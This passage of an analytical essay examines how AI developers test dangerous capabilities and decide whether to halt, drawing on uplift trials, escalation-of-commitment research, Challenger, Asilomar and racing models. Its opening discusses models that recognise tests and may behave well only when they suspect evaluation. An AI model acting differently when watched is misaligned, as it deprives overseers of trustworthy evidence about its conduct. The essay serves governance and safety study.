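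Three incidents in 141,006 is a very low rate, but it is hard to know what it measures. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may be more reckless than usual because it expects no consequences, or more careful because it expects to be examined. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks this undermines the results more than Anthropic allows, especially in the most important case, where a model has dangerous aims. Such a model would have the strongest reason to behave well when it suspected a test.

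### From a test score to harm in the world

Even an accurate score measures a stand-in for the thing people fear. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a study much like the wet-lab trial but entirely on screen. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many of the written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training did the programming tasks. These groups are small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results contrast sharply with those of the wet-lab trial, and the two studies, which came out within days of each other, would lead a cautious reader to different conclusions.

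One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. If the need for it is a high barrier, on-screen tests exaggerate the danger. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the barrier is low, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The wet-lab trial gives some support to this view. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it.

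The laboratory trial was also a stand-in. The participants had an easier task than a real attacker in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret. But they also had only eight weeks, worked alone and had no particular motive to succeed. Anthropic said that even strong scores were hard to translate into how much Claude would help someone over months of real work, partly because nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be.

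### What an alarm is worth

A made-up example shows how errors like these affect a decision. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. So 80 of the 170 flagged models, or 47%, are dangerous. Of the 830 models that the test passes, 20 are dangerous, or about 2%.

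If poor elicitation halved the number of dangerous models the test caught, a clean result would be much less reassuring. If the test were nearly saturated and also flagged most harmless models, an alarm would barely raise the chance of danger above the 10% it was before the test.

| Test (one model in ten is dangerous) | Danger after an alarm | Danger after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 47% | 2% |
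| Poor elicitation: catches 40%, wrongly flags 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Nearly saturated: catches 98%, wrongly flags 80% | 12% | 1% |

The answer also depends on what people believed beforehand. If the original test raises an alarm, someone who thought that only one model in a hundred is dangerous should put the chance that this model is dangerous at about 7%. Someone who started at one in three should put it at 80%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but the test is too weak to bring their estimates close together.

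Whether to stop depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the expected harm if a dangerous model goes ahead, and *C* the cost of delay. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. After an alarm, *p* is 47%, so the developer should stop if the harm is more than about twice the cost of delay. With no alarm, it should stop only if the harm is more than about 42 times the cost. The test result therefore changes the decision only when the harm is between about 2 and 42 times the cost.

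Anthropic's February report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If releasing a dangerous model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster on that scale, the expected harm from releasing it is $1.6 billion. After an alarm, the model has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is about $750 million and the developer should accept a delay that costs $200 million. After a clean result, the expected harm is only about $40 million, so the developer should go ahead with the release.

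A colleague who thinks the added chance is one in 100,000 would count $75 million after the same alarm and carry on. Another who thinks it is one in 1,000 would count nearly $400 million after a clean result, and stop anyway. No trial has measured this number, and it is hard to see how one could. These three people might agree about every test score and still never agree about a halt. (The calculation also assumes that stopping prevents the harm, which it may not if a rival soon releases a similar model.)

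### Treating "cannot rule it out" as a yes

One response to ambiguous test results is to act as though the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg, who examined the tests behind the decision for the research group Epoch AI, quote Anthropic's statement that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026.

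The case for this rule is strong when the possible harm far outweighs the burden of the precaution, as in the example of the colleague who would stop after a clean result. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve weak tests, because they have to act unless they can show safety. If they had to act only when a test proved danger, they could carry on whenever their tests were too weak to prove it.

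The precautionary rule is hard to apply because "ruled out" has no natural meaning. A clean result in the example still leaves a 2% chance of danger, and whether that counts as ruled out is a judgement about stakes that the rule does not settle. As tests saturate, the rule also stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic now requires ASL-3 safeguards for every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and it is hard to imagine a quick test that would exempt a stronger model.

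This is tolerable for safeguards, which Anthropic managed to put in place at a cost it considered reasonable. But if the same rule halted training until tests ruled danger out, training might never resume, even though no one had argued for a permanent stop.

A developer may also take precautions instead of measuring what a model can do. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the result could change which safeguards apply. The planning score it listed for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was therefore Opus 4's score from the year before. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it leaves the company with the least direct evidence about its strongest models.

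A precautionary safeguard also has to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported a gap in the filters' coverage of contractor chats that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. The gap covered the whole time the company was describing the filters as its answer to the uncertainty.

How strictly the rule should apply may depend mainly on whether a decision can be reversed. The METR post on the wet-lab trial argues that a company can release a model that it alone hosts, and tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more danger, provided that misuse in the meantime is unlikely. It cannot take back published weights. On this view, unclear evidence is a good reason to add protections early and to refuse irreversible steps. It is a weaker reason to stop training, because the developer can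 still stop later. That reasoning does not hold if the model could do serious damage inside the company before then.

### Judgement in place of thresholds

Others conclude that thresholds are too blunt to justify halting a project, and that people should weigh all the evidence instead. Thresholds can be hard to test. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed one for the point at which AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research. A company reaches it when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The definition is clear enough, but no company is going to make those cuts to test it. Clymer and colleagues described their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on when protections must be ready.

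Experts disagree about whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement about pausing produced the second-widest split, and 22% of those who answered neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents were far more supportive of using risk thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny before deployment, which scored 1.49 on average.

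Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest attempt so far to judge the evidence as a whole. They have an advantage over a single score because readers can weigh each piece of evidence against the others. For example, readers can give less weight to a high score if the filters work, or to a low score if the model may have recognised the test.

But the judgements have not always been well supported. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. A long report can also rest on limited evidence. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR examined the public evidence and found that this judgement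 rested mostly on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had given feedback on chemical weapons.

A written judgement can at least be checked, and METR could make its criticism only because Anthropic had set out its reasoning. The more serious problem arises when the evidence is unclear and the people judging it would prefer to continue. Without a threshold fixed in advance, which they would have to explain away, they can let many reassuring results outweigh one bad one. Mowshowitz argues on these grounds that companies should honour thresholds even when a crossing looks harmless. He expects them to find reasons why a particular result should not count, especially when they are rushing to release a model, and thinks they should make some real sacrifices to keep their promises credible. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions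 so far about which models to release and when.

Thresholds and judgement can work together if crossing a threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a model crossed the threshold, or the developer could not rule out that it had, work would wait until the developer persuaded someone else that continuing was safe. This leaves room for judgement about a test that every model passes, but prevents the developer from treating its own uncertainty as permission to continue. The arrangement depends heavily on who the developer has to persuade. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that experts agreed with most strongly was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

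## Why might people not stop their own project?

People often carry on with projects that are going badly even when no rival is pushing them, and researchers have studied why since the 1970s. An AI company might therefore carry on even if it had no competitors and nobody else would build its model, although it would have less reason to hurry and stopping would do more good.

One likely cause is what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In the closely related sunk-cost effect, people keep going because of money or time they can't get back. Escalation depends instead on who made the first decision, so a manager who takes over a failing project inherits its costs but has no choice of her own to defend.

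### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw published the best-known experiment in 1976. He asked business students to imagine being an executive at a company with falling profits and to put $10 million of extra research money into one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The students then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years. For half of them, the division they had picked kept losing money while the other recovered, and for the rest it was the reverse. Finally, they had another $20 million to divide between the divisions as they wished.

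*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) describes an experiment by Staw in which students chose a division to fund and later decided how much new money to give it. Students whose division had failed gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, while those whose division had recovered gave it 46.0%, or about $9 million. Students who were told that somebody else had made the first choice put much less into a failing division. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, because only the students who had made the first choice had a decision of their own to justify by helping the division recover.

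### How well the finding has held up

Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and their 96 participants gave the failing division only 46% of the money. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons, 365 students reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good news.

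Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) also tested 365 people, using a Polish translation of Staw's scenario. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference whether they had picked the division themselves. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask participants to explain their first choice. Giving reasons might make people feel more bound by a decision, but Armstrong and colleagues did ask for reasons and found no escalation either.

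Some results are more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for his claims about responsibility. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled earlier research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and found that people who were responsible for the first decision persisted more on average. A pooled average can be too high, though, if journals mostly published experiments that found an effect.

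The experiments are also rather artificial. Most give participants a short written description of a simple project at one moment, as Meyer (2012) pointed out in *Early termination of failing projects*. Real managers have more at stake and know far more about their projects, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in practice. Responsibility probably makes some people persist, but much less reliably than Staw's figures suggest.

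How people treat evidence may matter more for AI than how they divide imaginary money. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, found in three experiments that people responsible for a failing investment didn't avoid bad news and looked for further information as fairly as anyone else. But they rated what they found in a way that favoured investing again, and this explained part of the extra money they put in. A company could therefore run every sensible test on a model, publish all the results, and still read them too generously.

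### Drug companies with a single drug

Drug development provides evidence from real decisions. A new drug goes through three phases of human trials, and after each phase the company must decide whether to pay for the next. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms, which had many drugs, with early-stage firms, which had nothing on the market and usually only one or two drugs in development.

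They began with a simple model of a firm deciding whether to run a Phase II drug trial. Let *p* be the chance that the trial succeeds, *X* the drug's value if it does, *I* the cost of the trial, and *A* what the firm could recover by abandoning the drug. The firm should continue if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But a manager may also benefit personally from continuing, for example by keeping a job or preserving the value of years of specialised knowledge. If that private benefit is *b*, the manager continues whenever *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*.

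Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of success and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. The trial costs $23.5 million, and the firm could sell the compound for $10 million. Continuing has an expected value of $6.5 million, so the firm should sell. A manager who personally values keeping the project going at $5 million will run the trial anyway. This extra value, *b*, can reflect sincere over-optimism about the drug as well as self-interest. In a mature firm, someone more senior chooses among many drugs and has little reason to favour any one of them.

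| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms with under $30 million in cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of these, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The early-stage firms pushed a larger share of their drugs forward and got worse results. In Phase II, tumours shrank in 6% of their patients, compared with about 12% of the mature firms' patients. The rate was lowest, at about 4%, for early-stage firms with plenty of cash. Firms with little cash had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial, which probably stopped some of the weaker projects.

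Guedj and Scharfstein also found little evidence that early-stage firms were gambling on drugs with bigger payoffs. Controlling for market size and the drug's novelty made almost no difference to their results, and the drugs that early-stage firms launched sold less. First-year sales averaged $12.7 million, against $99.7 million for mature firms, though the comparison included only seven early-stage launches.

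Reluctance to stop can't explain everything in the table. Only 8% of the early-stage firms' drugs reached Phase III (8 of 96), compared with 16% of the mature firms' drugs (22 of 139). If the early-stage firms had started with equally good drugs and merely been more lenient, their share should have been at least as large. They probably had weaker drugs to begin with, or less skill at running trials. Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, who cover more than 3,000 drug projects in *A Breath of Fresh Air*, point out that firms choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so differences in success rates also reflect those choices.

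If the pattern carries over to AI, a developer's willingness to stop should depend on what it would give up. A company that withholds one model can offer customers another, much as a mature drug firm can move on to its next compound, but one that stops training frontier models altogether may have nothing else to sell. This would be a bigger problem for OpenAI or Anthropic than for Google, which has other large businesses.

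### Why bad news fails to travel upward

In a survey of auditors that Keil, Mann and Rai published in 2000, between 30% and 40% of software projects showed some escalation, meaning that they continued despite signs of trouble. Desai and Chulkov, in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, also describe escalation as common and give both rational and irrational reasons for it. For instance, a company may continue a doubtful project because it expects to learn soon whether the project will work. The person with the power to stop a project may also not know that it is in trouble.

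Senior managers mostly learn about a project from status reports, and these tend to be too cheerful. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers and found that they slanted 60% of their reports, and were twice as likely to make things look better as worse. Keil's work with Jeff Smith describes what has to happen before someone passes on bad news. An employee has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious enough to report, feel personally responsible for reporting it, and then accept the risk of being blamed. (Protection for staff who speak up lowers that last barrier but not the others.)

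A warning is more likely to be softened if it has to pass through several people. If each of four managers has an 80% chance of passing it on without softening it, the person at the top will hear the original warning only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This can happen without anyone lying, since each manager may just add some context or wait for one more test.

Manasclerk's *The Abilene Paradox of Escalation* (2004), a blog post drawing on an article by Keil and Ramiro Montealegre, describes the London Stock Exchange's Taurus project. In its account, the exchange's chief wanted to end the project, but people kept assuring him that everything was fine. He resigned the day after he finally cancelled it. Anyone at the exchange who was thinking of stopping a project would have noticed his resignation.

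### How damage came to look normal on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why shuttle flights had continued anyway, and rejected the usual explanation that managers had knowingly taken safety risks to keep to a schedule.

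The original design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When damage first appeared, engineers studied it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each exception became the starting point for the next review, so when a later flight came back with somewhat worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it happened even though the engineers mostly followed NASA's review procedures.

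Unusually cold weather was forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because cold might stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

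Part of the trouble was that people had looked only at flights with damaged seals, among which temperature seemed to make little difference. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, the link to low temperatures became obvious. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights with seal temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

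Thiokol engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the Challenger launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove that a launch was safe. AI developers' standards could shift in a similar way. Google's staff could have a sensible reason for each change to an alert threshold and still end up far from the original one without ever deciding to abandon it.

### What might keep an AI company going

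Nobody appears to have studied halting decisions at AI companies as closely as Guedj and Scharfstein studied drug trials. The best evidence is what people in the field have said and done.

Many employees receive part of their pay in shares, so a long halt could reduce their own savings. These shares can make up most of a family's wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said that it would not take back such shares. Few people would find it easy to judge an ambiguous test impartially when that much money depended on their decision.

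People who think that frontier AI cannot be made safe are unlikely to take a job building it, and some who come to think so will leave. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Each such departure leaves the remaining staff, on average, a little more confident that AI can be made safe. Many who stay are still worried, as the employees' petition of summer 2026 shows. But the signers asked for a slowdown for everyone, which is easier to support than stopping one's own project.

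The work is also exciting and brings prestige. In 2015 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was working on it, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

AI also differs from the failing projects in this research because the results that should cause alarm are often signs of success. Staw's students saw their division lose money. When OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a hacking test, it did very well what its makers had trained it to do, and customers pay partly for the same skill with code. The team therefore has no failure to admit and good reason to be proud. Shareholders may also have less reason to restrain managers. They lose much of the money when a drug company runs a hopeless trial, but most victims of a disaster caused by a dangerous model would be outsiders,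 so shareholders may be as keen to continue as the managers are.

### When carrying on is reasonable

Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that much of what psychologists call escalation may not be an error. Staw's students never learned how much another million dollars would earn in either division, so nobody could say what the right choice was. A struggling division may be where money would help most. Armstrong and colleagues agreed, and thought their own students gave sensible reasons. Many wanted to spread the money while things were uncertain and to avoid abrupt changes until they knew more.

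There is a serious argument for trusting developers when a test result is unclear. A good deal more is usually known about the model, mostly by the people who built it. Continuing may also produce the information needed to settle the question. Amodei's case for pacing, for example, relies partly on how much researchers can learn from current models. The argument is much weaker when a company can't reverse its mistakes, because clear evidence could then come only after the harm has happened.

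People also make the opposite mistake and stop too early. Chip Heath (1995) found that people set a mental budget for a project and tend to stop once they have spent it, even when the next dollar would bring back more than a dollar. They were more likely to overspend when the costs were hard to track. Abandoning a useful AI system too early could also do harm, for instance if it would have sped up medical research. Companies may learn from past mistakes of either kind. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in two experiments with innovation managers that having persisted too long affects later decisions differently from having given up too soon.

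Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, found that past spending had less influence on whether people continued when continuing would hurt someone else. That is encouraging, but the harm was built into the scenarios, whereas an AI team with an ambiguous test result would first have to believe that harm was likely.

### Scientists who did stop

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

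By 1974 the technique, known as recombinant DNA, had become much easier. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would add tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria. Researchers complied, although no law required them to. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. The feared dangers did not materialise, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. Sceptics can fairly say that the moratorium turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in advance, and the delay lasted only seven months.

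The Manhattan Project is closer to the imaginary company with no competitors. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, those with access to the intelligence could see that Germany would not. The work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left at that point for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he tried to explain why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb.

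These well-known cases have less in common than may appear. Rotblat made a personal decision to leave, and his departure did not slow work on the bomb. He had joined for one reason, so he knew what would make him leave, and the evidence was clear when it came. He also had a university post in Liverpool to return to.

The biologists did halt a line of research, but under favourable conditions. Few of them had begun the experiments, so little money or pride was at stake. They could do other work in the meantime, and the planned meeting gave the pause an end point. They also did not have to show that the experiments were dangerous, only that nobody could say they were safe. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Berg stressed that the scientists who raised the alarm had worked in public institutions. He thought it would be too late to do the same in a field once company scientists dominated it.

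OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in July 2026 was relatively easy because it was brief, it had a specific purpose, and staff had other work to do. An open-ended pause in training would be much harder, since it would put a company's main business at risk and there would be no agreed way to end the pause.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to bad news. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets beforehand, with the understanding that missing them would change the policy. Making failure less threatening to the decision-maker also helped. Holding people accountable for how they made a decision, rather than for how it turned out, looked just as promising. But a 2021 attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues to replicate the accountability findings failed,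 according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried again with an even stronger form of accountability.

A capability threshold is similar to a minimum target, except that the developer has to act when a model does too well. Fixing the threshold early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But most capability thresholds take far more judgement to apply than a sales target does, and the people who set them may also be able to change them. Heath's findings also suggest that fixed limits will sometimes make people stop too early, which is acceptable only when carrying on could do much more harm than stopping.

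Another remedy is to plan when to think again. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, asked people to form an if-then plan to deliberate carefully at a critical point. This made them less likely to stick with a failing course in all three experiments, one using a standard escalation scenario and two using a task based on poker. Such a plan is much easier for a company to adopt than a promise to halt, since it commits staff only to a proper discussion. But it depends on staff recognising the critical point when they reach it, and on further thought not just producing better excuses.

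Companies can also let someone who did not start a project decide whether to continue it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) studied 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks tended to write off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may have seen the loans more clearly, but they could also blame the losses on their predecessors, some of whom may have left because of the bad loans. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it, and no support for the related advice to reduce the risk that comes with failure.

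A new reviewer may not be independent enough. *Vicarious entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) showed that people who felt connected to the first decision-maker put more money into that person's failing project, as though they had to justify it themselves. Taking that person's perspective was enough to create the connection, and so was mutual dependence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work alongside the people whose models they judge, so both kinds of connection are likely. Medical trials often avoid this by giving the interim results to a monitoring board from outside the team.

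## Does competition make it pointless to stop alone?

A company could hand its decisions to outside reviewers, set its limits in advance, and still carry on because it expects a rival to build the same model anyway. By July 2026 this reasoning was close to standard in the industry. Axios reported that the people building AI in America increasingly thought they might soon have to slow down, and that no laboratory could risk doing so alone.

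How much a company achieves by halting alone depends on how far ahead it is, how close its rivals are to one another, and what kind of harm it is trying to prevent.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

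A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the rival accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The rival can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which gives it an average of just under *s* − *d*. It will accept defeat if

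*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level as high as *d*/*e*, capped at 1. If it is more careful, the rival overtakes it by taking fewer precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.7, the rival would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.35 for accepting defeat. At 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2 to the rival, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is only 0.2, the same lead allows the leader to be completely safe.

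The two teams in this example both want to avoid a disaster, but they run a 60% risk of one because each also wants to win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also considered races in which teams know less about one another. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
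|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here, as one would expect. Surprisingly, the risk falls when teams know less about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind knows it must cut corners to win, and a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks.

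### What the model leaves out

Real companies differ from these teams in several ways that make caution less of a disadvantage. The race in the model ends with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and several can prosper at once. In the model, safety only holds a team back, but in practice customers want models that do as they are told, and Anthropic found the burden of its ASL-3 safeguards manageable. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, and no regulator oversees them.

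Other differences between the model and reality make matters worse. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a real company in fourth place can also do a lot of damage. And if the first AI to automate AI research gave its owner a lasting lead, the real race would become much more like one with a single winner.

How careful a leader can be depends on how much the company in second place would mind seeing it win. A leader that others trust not to abuse its position therefore gives them less reason to cut corners on safety. Rival governments are presumably more hostile to each other than American companies are, so a lead that allows a good deal of caution among American companies may allow much less when the rival is a foreign government.

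The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it leaves out quitting, the choice that matters most here. That choice is easy to add. Suppose the leader in the example above quits for good. Its rival then has no one to beat and can take full precautions. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero, and the leader gets 0.5 from the rival's success, more than the 0.4 it could expect from racing.

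With a third team just 0.05 behind the second, the leader's exit raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%, because the second team can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.1 or less. If the third team were 0.4 behind, the leader's exit would lower the chance to 20%.

In this model, a lone halt can make things much better or much worse, depending on how close the remaining companies are to each other. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is closer to the bad case. The good case also requires the remaining company to use its freedom to be careful, and it might use it to make more money instead.

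### When everyone means well

A dangerous project can go ahead even if none of the developers cares about winning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered groups in which every member wants only the common good and any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the step is worthwhile, and the step happens if a single member is optimistic enough. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done it and hadn't, but that made no difference once he had.

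If each of *N* developers has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, that is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much difference one company makes by stopping. If one of the five is certain to halt training, only four might continue, and the chance that at least one does falls from 41% to 34%.

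Independent errors are probably too pessimistic an assumption. AI companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistake together. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance would be 10% however many of them there were. (Shared errors have a drawback of their own, since nobody is left to notice the mistake.)

Developers can also correct for the curse. A company that is alone in thinking a project safe should ask why everyone else disagrees, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much stronger the evidence should be in a simple case where the value of a project and the errors in judging it are equally variable. If there are two agents, each should act only if the project looks better than neutral by about half the typical error. With four agents, that margin rises to the full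 typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise treats the curse as an avoidable problem for people who ignore their own fallibility.

This advice is hard to follow in a commercial race. When a rival goes quiet, a company can't easily tell whether the rival stopped a training run out of fear, ran short of chips or is keeping its progress secret. If a company publishes its reason for halting, others can learn from it.

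### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic used the argument about rivals to give up the best-known promise to halt in the industry.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The second version, in October 2024, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in the words of the change log to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Both commitments applied regardless of what competitors did, with two exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The 2024 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous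 threshold without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't steal and misuse the weights. Anthropic planned ambitious security research of its own, but wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

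Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if one paused to add safety measures while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

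Anthropic had other reasons too, including ambiguous tests and a political climate that favoured growth over regulation. It also worried about safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had described meeting that standard as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had tied its promise to a standard like that, it could have been obliged to halt with no way to meet the conditions for resuming.

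The new policy still included some promises about competitors, in an appendix. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic uses its existing threshold for automated AI research to decide which models qualify.

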